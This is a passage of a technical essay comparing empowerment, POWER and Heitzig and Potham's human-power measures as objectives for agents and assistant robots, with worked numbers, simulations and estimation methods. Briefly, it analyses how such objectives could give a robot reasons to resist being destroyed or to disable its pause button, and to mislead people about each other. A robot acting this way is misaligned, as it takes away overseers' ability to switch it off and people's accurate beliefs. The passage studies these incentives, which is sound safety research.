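| Nothing | 2.99 |
| Secretly disconnects the deadly button | 2.99 |
| Visibly removes the deadly button | 3.17 |
| Tells the person which button is deadly | 3.32 |

Secretly disconnecting the deadly button saves lives but doesn't change the empowerment score. Whether the button kills or does nothing, pressing it produces a tenth outcome, and the formula counts either one the same way. Telling the person about the deadly button gets the highest score because they can then choose among all ten outcomes, including death.

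That ranking is reasonable for someone who remembers the warning and never presses the wrong button. Channel capacity assumes such a person because it is calculated for the best possible mix of actions, so mistakes count only if the model of the environment includes them as noise. A measure of effective empowerment, based on how the person actually acts, would drop this assumption. For a tired or forgetful person, removing the button might be much better than a warning.

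### POWER, the average attainable value

Other measures of control rank the same gambles differently. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, define a quantity called POWER, which is roughly how well an agent could do on average if someone gave it a random goal. They assign every state a random reward, work out the highest discounted total the agent could obtain, and average this over all the ways of assigning rewards. If V*(s, γ) is that average and r̄ is the average reward of a single state, then

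POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (V*(s, γ) − r̄).

The subtraction removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change, and the factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. Turner and colleagues used POWER to study whether agents with many different goals would tend to gain control and avoid being switched off. They did not propose it as an objective for machines.

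If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent can choose one of n places and stay there for good, its POWER is the expected maximum of n random draws. This is n/(n + 1), or 0.80 for four places and 0.94 for 16. The dead state has a POWER of 0.5 instead of zero, because a random goal is as likely to assign a high reward to it as to any other state.

The gamble between 16 options and one has an expected POWER of 0.72, equal to the POWER of about 2.6 sure options. POWER therefore implies more risk aversion than empowerment does, because it never exceeds 1, however many options the agent gains. For the dangerous road, the highest acceptable risk of death falls from 33% under empowerment to 23% under POWER.

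Noise can also lower POWER while leaving empowerment unchanged. In the earlier example of two doors, each leading to a random one of 50 spots, empowerment was one bit, the same as for two reliable actions. POWER is 0.67 for two reliable actions but only about 0.52 for the two doors, which are little help in reaching a particular spot. The expected reward from a door is the average reward of 50 spots, which is nearly always close to a half.

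Turner and colleagues list other objections to empowerment in an appendix. Empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, and in one of their two counterexamples, one state's empowerment keeps changing between odd and even horizons, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. In the other, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives more control over the whole path.

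Two railway stations can illustrate the second problem. At the first, one train stops for lunch in a village and ends in the capital, while another stops for lunch in a market town and ends at the coast. At the second, passengers can combine either lunch stop with either destination. Both stations offer one bit of empowerment over the lunch stop and one bit over the destination, but the first allows only two journeys and the second allows four. Only the second lets a passenger have lunch in the village and spend the evening at the coast.

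Both counterexamples are deterministic, so they concern choices over time, not risk. According to an early version of the paper, adding up the discounted scores for every horizon would not solve the problem. According to a later version, however, empowerment could perhaps be adjusted by measuring the capacity between actions and whole trajectories. This gives the correct values for the railway stations, one bit and two bits.

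### A measure that rewards reliability

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a measure specifically for machines that assist people. It starts with a set of possible goals, such as reaching a particular place. For each goal g, the robot estimates the probability V(g) that the person would attain it if they wanted to. The person's power, in bits, is

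W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V(g)^ζ.

If the person can attain any of k goals with certainty, W is log₂ k, the same as empowerment. The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham set it above 1, so a 50% chance of attaining a goal counts for less than half as much as certainty. They use ζ = 2 in their experiment.

With that value, the two doors that lead to random spots score −4.64 bits instead of 1, because each of the 100 spots can be reached only with probability 1/50. The controls that work in reverse half of the time score −1 bit without a warning and 1 bit with one. The warning therefore raises the score by two bits, while it raises empowerment by one bit.

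Heitzig and Potham analyse a closely related case in which a robot can do task A or task B and the person has two buttons. If the robot simply does one of the tasks, the person's power is 0 bits. If it offers the buttons without saying what they do, the person's power is −1 bit. If it labels them and commits to obeying, power approaches 1 bit for a sufficiently rational person. The robot therefore has a reason to label the buttons, and to do a task unasked rather than offer unlabelled buttons. This result depends partly on the model's assumption that people expect the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates rather than for realism.

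The model also allows for mistakes. A person sometimes follows habit and otherwise chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with a parameter β for how reliably they do so. Leaving habit aside, the best number of options for the robot to offer is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about six when β = 2 and ζ = 2. The person's power is 1.09 bits with six options but falls to 0.65 with 20 because they choose wrongly more often. If the model left out mistakes, empowerment would rise from 2.58 bits with six options to 4.32 with 20.

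Two further exponents come in when the robot combines the power of several people into its own reward:

U = −(Σ X^(−ξ))^η,

where the sum is over people. The exponent ξ controls aversion to inequality. Suppose two people have one bit each, and the robot could leave one with nothing and give the other ten bits. Total empowerment would rise from two bits to ten. With ξ = 1 the robot refuses, because no gain to someone who already has at least one bit can make up for taking away another person's last binary choice. The exponent η, which Heitzig and Potham set above 1, discourages the robot from trading power now against power later.

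Because the robot averages U over uncertain outcomes, ξ and η also make it averse to risk, even when there is only one person. The table compares the three measures for a perfectly rational person with lasting options, using the experiment's values of ξ = 1 and η = 1.1.

| Measure | Sure options worth as much as a fair gamble between 16 and 1 | Highest one-off risk of death worth taking to go from 4 options to 8 |
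|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 4 | 33% |
| POWER | 2.6 | 23% |
| Heitzig and Potham | 1.8 | 13% |

Even a 13% risk of death is high for doubling a small number of options. All three measures give death a finite score, so an agent maximizing any of them will accept some risk of dying.

### The price of more caution

A robot that is more averse to risk may also be more willing to restrict people. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. They calculate that for a person with 100 options and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would provide the pill only if the chance of the person taking it was below about one in a million per step. By a similar calculation, a robot maximising discounted empowerment would tolerate a chance of about two in 100,000, and one maximising one-step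 capacity would always provide the pill.

The same reasoning applies to a button that destroys the robot. If the robot's help greatly increases the person's power, destroying the robot permanently removes that added power. In most cases the robot would let the person pause it but not destroy it, and it might disable the pause button too if it assigned a high enough value to its help. A designer who wants people to be able to switch the robot off may worry more about this than about too little caution around cliffs.

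The metric does not always favour honest warnings either. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people can each cooperate or defect. If each correctly predicts what the other will do, one is certain to reach their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If each wrongly believes the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a three-in-four chance. The robot's reward is higher in the second case, so it has an incentive to mislead them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour as a possible remedy.

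These cases are theoretical. In the paper's only experiment, a robot in a small grid world learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a simulated person's way. It did so without knowing where the person wanted to go, which supports the basic idea. But the experiment had only one simulated person and no pills, cliffs or destroy buttons.

### Replies on behalf of empowerment

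A defender of empowerment can accept much of this and repair the formula. If unreliable outcomes should count against a state, one can subtract a penalty for noise. Heitzig and Potham write down such a version themselves:

max over p(a) of [I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A)].

They prove that, for a single choice by a fully rational person, it never exceeds their measure. For the two doors with ζ = 2, it gives 1 − 5.64 = −4.64 bits, the same as their measure. Anyone who considers indifference to this kind of noise a fault can therefore easily remove it.

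The channel can also include human error if its input is the person's intention instead of their action, with slips treated as noise between the two. With the same error model as before and β = 2, capacity is 0.67 bits for six options and 0.41 bits for 20, so an assistant would again avoid offering too many. This measure still misses some errors, because a person who reliably did the opposite of what they intended would have full capacity.

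The rival measures also require more assumptions. POWER depends on the assumed distribution of rewards over states, and the uniform distribution is used for convenience. Heitzig and Potham's metric needs a set of goals and a model of the person's habits, beliefs and rationality. They warn that a robot might learn a convenient but inaccurate model of people, which would lead to wishful thinking. Basic empowerment needs only the available actions, the observations, a horizon and a model of what the actions do. Needing fewer assumptions helps a robot exploring a new body, but it matters less for an assistant deciding about railings and bans, because the earlier calculations already depended on a forecast of human behaviour.

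Another reply is that empowerment was never meant to be the whole objective. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment* (2020), Catenacci Volpi and Polani have an agent pursue an external goal while staying as empowered as possible, and study how this helps when goals are uncertain or change. A designer could make survival part of the goal and use empowerment to choose among the plans that satisfy it.

A designer could also give death a negative score. Counting death as −97 bits per step instead of zero would lower the highest acceptable risk on the dangerous road from 33% to 1%. But information theory provides no reason to choose −97 over any other number, so the designer would have to decide how much a life is worth relative to a bit of control.

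## Calculated examples: unpredictable agents and a windy bridge

Researchers have computed empowerment in simulated worlds small enough to trace a score to its cause. In a 2013 study, an agent that maximised its empowerment kept clear of a neighbour that moved at random but often ran into one that moved in a straight line. In a 2025 study, an agent guided by the standard score avoided a windy bridge, but it crossed when guided by a new version that allows for reacting to the wind. However, the new version counts some of the wind as the agent's own influence.

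### Measuring noise that differs from place to place

An agent can avoid noisy places only if the noise term in its score changes from place to place. The fast Gaussian method for continuous worlds originally modelled the outcome as a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise of fixed size, so states differed only in how far the actions could move the outcome. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) instead estimated both the linear function and the noise from samples.

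Their method starts the simulation in a given state, tries many action sequences, and records the actions A and the sensor readings S that follow. It then computes a covariance matrix from these samples. One block, K_AA, records how the actions vary, another, K_SS, how the readings vary, and a third, K_SA, how the two vary together (K_AS is the same block transposed). If all the averages are zero, the best linear prediction of the readings after actions a is

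K_SA K_AA⁻¹ a,

and the covariance that remains around this prediction is

K_S|A = K_SS − K_SA K_AA⁻¹ K_AS.

The prediction carries the signal, and the remaining covariance is the noise. The paper prints both formulas with the action and sensor blocks swapped. The error is easy to miss because the experiment has four action variables and four sensor variables, so the matrix dimensions match either way.

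With one action and one reading, the blocks are ordinary numbers. Suppose the action has variance 1 and the reading has variance 10. If their covariance is 3, the noise is 10 − 3² = 1 and the signal is 9, which gives 1.66 bits. If their covariance is 1, the noise is 9 and the signal is 1, which gives 0.08 bits. These are the two equal-variance states from the earlier discussion of Gaussian noise, and the samples can distinguish them.

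When there are several readings, the method rescales them so that the noise is equally large in every direction. It then finds the independent directions in which actions move the readings and divides a limited amount of action power among them. Power goes first to the direction where actions have the most effect. The next direction gets some once extra power would add as many bits there as in the first. The capacity is the sum of the Gaussian formula's results for each direction.

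Because its fit is linear, the method can miss an action's effect entirely. Turning 45 degrees to the left or right reduces an agent's forward progress by the same amount, so the covariance between the turn and the progress is zero, and the method counts all the variation in progress as noise. If an agent can turn by 45 or 22.5 degrees to either side or go straight on, its progress takes three different values. An agent that can tell them apart has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of empowerment, but the method gives zero. In their survey of the same year, Salge and colleagues list this inability to represent non-linear relationships among the method's drawbacks.

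### Two agents on a collision course

The simulated world is a plane with two round agents, each 30 centimetres across. At the start of each one-second step, an agent turns by up to 45 degrees either way and then accelerates at full power, so it chooses only its direction. Friction reduces its speed by 5% per step. Agents that touch bounce off each other without damage.

Salge and colleagues measured the empowerment of an agent that starts at one of many points on the plane, heading north-east. Its neighbour always starts at the same point, facing south-west. The neighbour turns at random in one scenario, holds a straight course in another, and stays still in a third. The agent's model includes the straight course and the fixed position but can't predict the random turns.

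For each starting point, they computed the agent's empowerment over four steps, taking its final position and velocity as the observation. They allowed five possible turns per step, giving 5⁴ = 625 sequences, and ran each sequence ten times. The ten runs differ only if the neighbour is random. The paper describes no other source of randomness, so with the other two neighbours the noise term must come entirely from fitting straight lines to turns and bounces. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, but the comparison between neighbours is more trustworthy because the same physics of turning and bouncing applies in all three scenarios.

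Far from the neighbour, the score is the same everywhere because the agent can travel only about 36 centimetres in four steps and has no chance of contact. Where only some of its action sequences lead to a collision, the score drops substantially if the neighbour moves randomly, much less if it moves in a straight line, and only slightly if it is fixed. The drop therefore comes mainly from the neighbour's unpredictability rather than the contact itself.

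Contact can even raise the score. If the two agents overlap at the start, the simulated collision force pushes them apart and gives the agent extra speed, whose direction it can partly control. Salge and colleagues compare this to a cyclist who starts at the top of a hill and can reach more places than one on flat ground. The gain is smaller with the random neighbour because the agent is less able to predict where the push will take it.

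### Hitting the predictable neighbour

Salge and colleagues then let the agent act on its scores. At each step it considered five turns and chose the one that led to the state with the highest four-step empowerment. Only three of the plotted paths ended in a collision when the neighbour moved at random, compared with most of them when it moved in a straight line. Bouncing off a neighbour does the agent no harm in this world, so it has no reason to steer around one whose movements it can predict.

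The paper illustrates this with a plot of individual paths and gives no collision rate. A neighbour that turns at random drifts off a head-on course by itself, so some of the difference may not come from the agent avoiding it. The maps of scores are better evidence because they compare the three neighbours at the same starting points, before the agent has acted.

Salge and colleagues accept that if the goal were to avoid obstacles, a purpose-built program would do it better. They also suggest that a designer could add a false rule to the agent's model, such as that any collision would break the agent, and they expect this to produce strict avoidance. Under the usual averaging rule, however, the agent would still take some risks. It would leave a safe place with 7 bits of empowerment for one with 8 bits if the risk of breaking down there was below one in eight.

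They also speculate that a robot in a crowded shopping street could model each person separately and operate closer to the people it can predict, with less chance of a collision. Their own simulation suggests the opposite, unless collisions harm the robot. When the simulated agent could predict its neighbour, it was able to avoid a collision but no longer had a reason to.

### Noise relative to the agent's model

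The random neighbour was unpredictable only to the agent. Its turns came from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number. An agent that knew the program and the starting number could have predicted every turn, so the neighbour would not have been a source of noise. An agent with no model of the straight-moving neighbour would have treated it as random and kept away. Salge and colleagues say that what matters is how well the agent's model predicts the neighbour, not how predetermined the neighbour's behaviour is.

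Some of this noise would disappear with experience, as it did for the buttons with unknown wiring. Salge and colleagues suggest that whether an empowered agent seeks such experience depends on how far ahead it looks.

Suppose that, compared with keeping away, staying near an unfamiliar neighbour lowers an agent's empowerment by one bit per step for ten steps. After that, staying raises it by half a bit per step, because the agent can use a predictable neighbour to change its own speed. If the agent maximizes the discounted sum of its empowerment, staying is better only when its discount factor is above 0.96. The greedy agent in the simulation compares only the next states, so it would leave at once and learn nothing about the neighbour. Leaving is the right choice if the neighbour moves randomly, but the agent may have to stay for a while to find this out.

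### Plans made in advance

The collision study probably overstates how much control the random neighbour takes away. When the agent scores a state, it evaluates each of the 625 sequences as if it would carry it out to the end, even if the neighbour swerves into its path. In reality, the agent could watch the neighbour and turn away. Standard empowerment has this limitation because it treats a whole sequence as one action chosen at the start.

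In a small example, an agent stands on a footbridge. Whatever it does first, a gust pushes it against the left or the right railing with equal probability. It then has four possible moves. From the left railing, moves 1 and 2 lead to spots X and Y on the far bank, while moves 3 and 4 end in the water. From the right railing, moves 3 and 4 lead to X and Y, while moves 1 and 2 end in the water.

If the agent has to choose its moves in advance, any plan has a 50% chance of ending in the water. It can still influence whether it heads for X or Y, so its open-loop empowerment is half a bit. If it can look first, it can reach X, Y or the water with certainty, which is worth log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. (The water counts because the agent could also choose it.)

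Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, had already made this point with a "dangerous" grid, where scores based on fixed sequences favoured a narrow corridor over a large square that an attentive agent could cross safely. They and others developed methods for learning reactive policies (rules that choose each action in light of what the agent has observed), which gave estimates or bounds. Tiomkin and colleagues wanted an exact quantity, and in their 2025 paper they define process empowerment as

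E_process(s₀) = max over policies of I(S_final; S₁, …, S_T, A₀, …, A_T | s₀).

Here s₀ is the starting state, S₁ to S_T are the states observed along the way, and A₀ to A_T are the actions. The maximum is over all policies that choose each action based on everything observed and done so far. On the footbridge, the railing and the last move together determine where the agent ends up, so there is no noise to subtract. Process empowerment is 1.58 bits, which is correct.

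In a deterministic world, the agent can work out every intermediate state from its own actions, so observing these states adds no information. Process empowerment then equals the open-loop score. Tiomkin and colleagues use this equality to check their definition.

### The alternating algorithm

To compute the maximum, Tiomkin and colleagues extended the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which finds the best mix of actions for an ordinary channel. Their version has a separate policy for each step. Each policy initially assigns random probabilities to the next action for every possible history of states and actions.

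The algorithm then alternates between two calculations. It uses Bayes' rule to find how probable each history is given each final state. After that, it updates the policies. The new probability of an action after a given history is proportional to

exp(future term + past term).

The future term is the information that the rest of the run, starting with that action, carries about the final state. The past term measures how well the final state identifies the history so far. An action therefore becomes more likely if it leads to situations where later events make a recognisable difference, and if the outcome also reflects what came before. The algorithm repeats both calculations until the policies stop changing.

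The policies for different steps can be updated in parallel, but the number of histories still grows exponentially. With four actions and four neighbouring cells, an agent can have up to 16 histories after one step and 256 after two. Tiomkin and colleagues studied only small, discrete worlds in this paper and left continuous ones for future work.

### Windy Bridge

The main example is a grid with a narrow strip of land on the left and a large open space on the right. A bridge three steps long connects them, with water on either side, and an agent that falls in can never leave. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability α, the noise level, it instead lands on one of the four neighbouring cells at random.

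At a noise level of 0.3, a move away from the edge of the grid goes as planned 77.5% of the time, because the random cell is sometimes the intended one. Three moves in a row go as planned only 47% of the time, so an agent that plans to cross the bridge and then turn is often not where the plan assumed after a few moves.

The open-loop score is moderately high on the left, drops towards the middle of the bridge, and then rises again. An agent that always moves towards a higher score stays on the left and never reaches the open space. Process empowerment rises steadily from left to right, so an agent following the same greedy rule crosses the bridge. At a noise level of 0.3, process empowerment averages 2.49 nats (3.59 bits) over the grid, equivalent to about 12 equally likely outcomes. The two scores are equal without noise. As noise increases, both fall and the gap between them widens.

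Some greedy agents can get past a dip in the score. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated pendulum that swings through low-empowerment states on its way to high-empowerment ones. It can't keep both its position and its speed, so sometimes every state it can reach next has lower empowerment than the current one. An agent walking on a grid has no momentum to carry it through a dip.

The agent may still be better off not crossing. On a bridge cell with water on both sides, a noise level of 0.3 gives the agent a 15% chance of landing in the water with each move along the bridge. If all three cells are like this, at least 39% of attempted crossings end in death, however well the agent reacts. Feedback helps only while the agent is still on the bridge, because it can't undo a fall. Tiomkin and colleagues treat the open space as desirable because it has high empowerment. A person who cared about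 survival might prefer the agent that stayed on the left, even though it stayed there because it estimated its own abilities poorly.

### Hallway and Race

Tiomkin and colleagues also tested whether empowerment could help an agent when obstacles and noise interfere with a preset rule that would otherwise solve the task. In both of their further worlds, the agent has a position and a velocity, and its actions change only the velocity. At each step, the agent may land on one of the eight surrounding cells at random. Otherwise, it follows either the preset rule or the empowerment-maximising rule, with fixed probabilities.

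In Hallway, the preset rule is to keep moving right, but a horseshoe-shaped obstacle stands in the way. Without noise, an agent that follows only this rule gets stuck a third of the time. Adding empowerment helps because an agent has fewer places to go inside the horseshoe, so it seeks higher empowerment by moving out and around. With a horizon of three, open-loop empowerment worked without noise but failed at noise levels of 0.2 and above, where process empowerment still guided the agent past the obstacle.

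In Race, a harder test, the preset rule takes the agent around a circular track but pushes it off in a few places, which is fatal. Without noise, both kinds of empowerment could compensate for these faults. At a noise level of 0.25, open-loop empowerment failed almost completely, while process empowerment still kept the agent on the track along most of the paths shown. Some paths stopped at a local maximum of the score, where no available move would have raised it.

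Tiomkin and colleagues call this effect "empowerment cushioning". In both worlds, the preset rule supplies the goal, and empowerment keeps the agent able to pursue it. The results support this more modest role better than they support using empowerment to choose the goal. However, the paper reports example paths and average scores, but not how often each method succeeded. It also doesn't compare the method with a controller that plans for the noise directly, so it doesn't show that empowerment is the best way to make such a rule robust.

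### A coin that stays where it lands

Process empowerment has a defect that would be easy to miss in these experiments. Suppose an agent watches someone toss a coin, which lands during the first step and does not move during the second. The agent cannot affect the coin, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. But process empowerment counts the intermediate state, in which the coin has already landed, as part of the input. This state predicts the final one perfectly, so process empowerment is one bit.

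This example is worked out from the definition and does not appear in the paper. It reflects a general rule for worlds in which the agent observes the whole state and the next state depends only on the current state and action. In such worlds, process empowerment simplifies to

max over policies of [H(S_final) − H(S_final | S_T, A_T)],

where S_T and A_T are the last state and action before the end. The second term is the noise of the final step only. Any earlier randomness that still affects the outcome stays in H(S_final) and counts in the agent's favour.

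Television static still scores zero, because the final picture doesn't depend on the one before it. But a machine that displays a random number between 1 and 16 and leaves it there scores four bits. An agent maximising process empowerment would choose watching this machine over standing next to a reliable switch, which scores one bit.

Wind that moves an agent has the same kind of lasting effect. In Windy Bridge, a noise level of 1 makes every move random, so the agent has no control. On open ground away from the edges and the water, three random moves produce 3.62 bits of variety. Subtracting the two bits of noise from the last move leaves a process empowerment of 1.62 bits. Without noise, the open-loop score and process empowerment would both be four bits there. As noise rises to 1, the open-loop score falls to zero, but process empowerment falls only to 1.62 bits. Tiomkin and colleagues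 attribute the widening gap to the agent's ability to compensate for noise, but at least some of it can come from counting noise as influence.

Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that process empowerment includes the influence of the observed states as well as the actions, and that this "specifically also incorporates the influence of process noise". They chose this form because their algorithm can compute it. For a stricter measure, they suggest keeping policies that react to intermediate states but leaving those states out of the information term, though they don't yet have an equally convenient algorithm for it.

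This stricter measure is most naturally read as the mutual information between the actions and the final state under the best reactive policy. It doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose the agent waits for the coin to land and then presses one of two disconnected buttons, the left for heads and the right for tails. Its actions now match the final state perfectly, so the stricter measure is also one bit, even though the agent has only copied the coin and not influenced it.

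### Separating reaction from influence

To give the coin a score of zero, a measure has to separate what the agent decides from what it merely observes. One way is to make the input a whole policy, chosen before anything random happens. The agent on the footbridge would still score 1.58 bits, because it could choose between the policies "get to X", "get to Y" and "get to the water". The coin would score zero, because no choice of policy would affect it. Gregor and colleagues use this kind of input, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* does too.

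The table compares the measures in bits.

| Situation | Open-loop | Process empowerment | Stricter variant | Policy chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge with a gust | 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Coin that stays where it lands | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three moves on open ground at noise level 1 | 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0 |

The drawback is the number of policies. For three steps with four actions, there are 64 fixed sequences. If each step can lead to any of four cells, there are 4²¹ policies, or more than four trillion, even counting only those that always choose the same action after the same observations. An exact calculation that lists them all is feasible only for the smallest examples.

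Directed information is another way to separate reaction from influence. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives the formula that Philippe Capdepuy used for this purpose in 2011. In the notation used here, and with the starting state given, it is

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₀, …, A_t; S_{t+1} | S₁, …, S_t),

where the sum is over the steps t. Each term counts only what the actions add to the prediction of the next state when the earlier states are already known. For the coin, the first term is zero because the agent acts before it can know the result. The second is zero because the coin is already on the table and the agent's copying adds nothing. On the footbridge, the best policy gives zero for the gust and 1.58 bits for the final move.

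Directed information also includes influence over intermediate states, so it differs slightly from a measure of influence over the final state alone. In the earlier example with two railway stations, it would be one bit at the station with two possible journeys and two bits at the station with four. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) proposes a more general form of directed information and shows that it covers existing definitions of empowerment.

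An exact algorithm may also be possible. For their alternating method, Tiomkin and colleagues cite Naiss and Permuter (2012), who extended the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to directed information. Running the Windy Bridge with such a measure would show how much of the reported advantage comes from the agent's reactions and how much from counting the wind.

### What a small world can settle

A counterexample in one small world is enough to refute a general claim. The persistent coin shows that a positive process score doesn't guarantee any control, however many experiments succeed. The footbridge shows that fixed sequences can understate control.

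A success in a small world proves much less. Tiomkin and colleagues say they designed their experiments to highlight the differences between the two scores, so the experiments can't show how often those differences matter elsewhere. Open-loop empowerment had worked in many earlier studies, which Tiomkin and colleagues attribute to "forgiving" worlds, where more noise made things gradually worse but didn't suddenly kill the agent. A designer would still have to find out whether a particular robot's environment is forgiving.

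Small worlds also leave out the problem of learning a model. In both studies, the agent calculated its scores using the simulation's actual rules and probabilities. A robot would have to estimate these, and it might mistake an unfamiliar person's behaviour for random behaviour, or a gusty bridge for a calm one. The collision study shows that such a mistake could change the robot's behaviour, but not by how much with a learned model.

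Following a score with a horizon of only three or four steps worked in most of these worlds, but Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well why such local scores so often lead agents to larger goals.

Some of the behaviour that researchers expect from empowerment can't occur on a small grid. *Scaling Empowered Agents* notes that most previous work used worlds small enough to list every state in a table. It describes an agent trained in a version of Crafter, a survival game with tools, materials and enemies. Without any reward from the game, the agent learned to collect materials, make tools, and fight or avoid zombies. Early in training it also built shelters.

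In the larger world, the designers measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, because an agent empowered over its own health might learn skills for lowering that health. They tracked the agent's achievements in the game separately, since a high information score does not guarantee meaningful behaviour.

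## How estimation methods react to noise

Crafter is too large a world for anyone to calculate exact channel capacities, so an empowered agent there maximizes an estimate. In a noisy world, one estimation method can overestimate empowerment while another underestimates it, even if the two agree in a predictable world.

A simple test case is a room with 10,000 cells where the agent has 100 action sequences, each of which takes it to a random cell. Its empowerment is zero, but estimates can range from zero to 13.3 bits depending on the method.

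### Sampling outcomes from a model

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm has to measure how far each action sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcome. For continuous outcomes this is an integral that usually has no exact solution. Jung and colleagues approximate it by Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces the integral with an average over random draws:

1. For each action sequence a, draw N outcomes s′₁, …, s′_N from a model of the environment.
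2. Calculate how probable each of these outcomes is under every sequence.
3. Estimate how distinctive each sequence is under the current mix p:
   d(a) = (1/N) Σⱼ log₂ [ p(s′ⱼ | s, a) / Σ_b p(b) p(s′ⱼ | s, b) ].
4. Multiply each sequence's weight by 2^d(a) and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the weighted average of d(a) stops changing. That average is the estimate.

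The noise can have any size and shape, as long as the model gives the right probabilities. In the random room, every cell is equally probable under every sequence, so the ratio in step 3 is always 1 and the estimate is exactly zero, even with one draw per sequence. Elsewhere the estimate depends on the draws and may be too high or too low. With 200 draws per sequence, the controller of Jung and colleagues kept a simulated bicycle upright from one starting condition but let it fall when it started from the mirror image of that condition. With more draws, the controller could keep it upright from both.

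The main drawback is the computing time, which grows with the square of the number of action sequences. With five actions, there are 125 three-step sequences, which take about three million operations per round, and 3,125 five-step sequences, which take nearly two billion. The agent has to repeat the calculation for every state it might enter next. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) judged the method too slow for controlling a robot in real time.

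Errors in the agent's model of the noise also carry over into the empowerment estimate. In one experiment by Jung and colleagues, the agent learned its model with Gaussian process regression, which predicts a bell curve of outcomes for each action. To predict several steps ahead, they fed the average prediction for one step into the next and ignored its uncertainty. They acknowledge that this tends to understate the variance, which makes empowerment look too high. If each step adds noise with a variance of 1 and all of it persists, the variance after three steps is 3, but the shortcut gives 1. With a signal variance of 9, the estimate is then 1.66 bits instead of 1. Jung and colleagues considered the error negligible for their short horizons. Standard Gaussian process regression also assumes the same noise everywhere, so it can miss a place that is noisier than the rest.

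Jung and colleagues used trial and error to choose how much noise to add to simulations that had none. With too little noise, every action sequence counts as distinct and every state scores close to the maximum, which is 6.97 bits for 125 sequences. With too much, the outcomes overlap and the scores no longer reflect differences between the actions' effects.

### Counting distinct final states

A much faster method, used by Salge and colleagues in a 2014 paper, is to simulate m random action sequences once each, count the distinct final states and take the logarithm. Their agent, in a world of blocks, could choose from 12 actions at each step. It sampled 1,000 of the roughly 15 quadrillion possible 15-step sequences.

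They designed the method for deterministic worlds, where a state that one sequence reaches once is a state the agent can reliably reach. There, the estimate can only be too low, because the sample may miss some states. If a random sequence ends in state s with probability p(s), and K states are reachable, the expected count is about

K − Σ (1 − p(s))^m.

In one test case, 91% of sequences lead to one state and 1% lead to each of nine others. A sample of 100 sequences reaches about 6.7 of the ten states on average, so the empowerment estimate is 2.7 bits instead of 3.3.

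Salge and colleagues point out two advantages of this error. The agent prefers states from which several routes lead to each outcome, so blocking one route matters less. The estimate's randomness can also push an agent out of a place where every move would lower its true score, such as the near side of the windy bridge.

Counting the distinct cells the agent reaches overestimates empowerment when there is noise. In the random room, 100 sequences run once each end in about 99.5 different cells, which gives an estimate of 6.6 bits when the true value is zero. More runs increase the error. If the agent runs each sequence 1,000 times, it visits practically all 10,000 cells and the estimate rises to 13.3 bits, although a choice among 100 sequences can convey at most 6.64 bits.

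Recording which sequence led to which cell and calculating the mutual information from the observed frequencies corrects the error only if each sequence is run many times. With one run per sequence, the estimate is still about 6.6 bits, because nearly every cell in the record was reached by only one sequence. The error shrinks slowly with more runs. By a standard approximation, it takes about 71,000 runs of each sequence to bring it below 0.1 bits. The Monte Carlo method avoids the problem because its model supplies the probabilities directly.

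### The variance of random outcomes

In a continuous world, nearly every run ends in a slightly different state, so counting is meaningless even without noise. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, needed a score that an assistant could calculate quickly enough to learn while a person was using it. They replaced the count with a variance:

1. Put the simulation in the state that needs a score.
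2. Take T random actions and record the final state.
3. Repeat both steps until there are N final states.
4. Flatten these states into a single list of numbers and return its variance.

The algorithm doesn't record the actions, so it can't separate variation caused by the agent's choices from variation caused by noise. For an outcome with one dimension, it returns the total variance, which is the signal variance plus the noise variance. A state with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 99 scores 100, while a state with variances of 9 and 1 scores 10. Their capacities are 0.007 and 1.66 bits, respectively. The first state scores ten times higher, although the second has more than 200 times as much empowerment.

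Du and colleagues state that the proxy relies on "an assumption of homogeneous noise and high SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). Homogeneous noise, meaning equal noise in every state, is the more important condition. If it holds and outcomes have one dimension, a larger total variance always means a larger signal, so the ranking is correct in principle. A high signal-to-noise ratio then keeps sampling error from hiding the difference. For example, if the noise variance is 99 everywhere, signal variances of 9 and 1 give totals of 108 and 100. A variance estimated from 100 runs is typically off by about 14%, which can hide this 8% difference.

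Even when signal-to-noise ratios are high, a score that adds signal and noise can misrank states by empowerment if their noise levels differ. A state with a signal of 990 and noise of 10 scores 1,000, and one with a signal of 500 and noise of 1 scores 501, but the second has more empowerment (4.48 bits against 3.32).

The proxy can fail even without noise, because variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Two outcomes ten metres apart have a variance of 25 and give one bit of empowerment. Five outcomes in a row, spaced one metre apart, have a variance of only 2 but give 2.32 bits.

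Taken literally, the flattening step adds another error. If every run ends at the point (100, 0), the outcome doesn't vary, but the flattened list alternates between 100 and 0 and so has a variance of 2,500.

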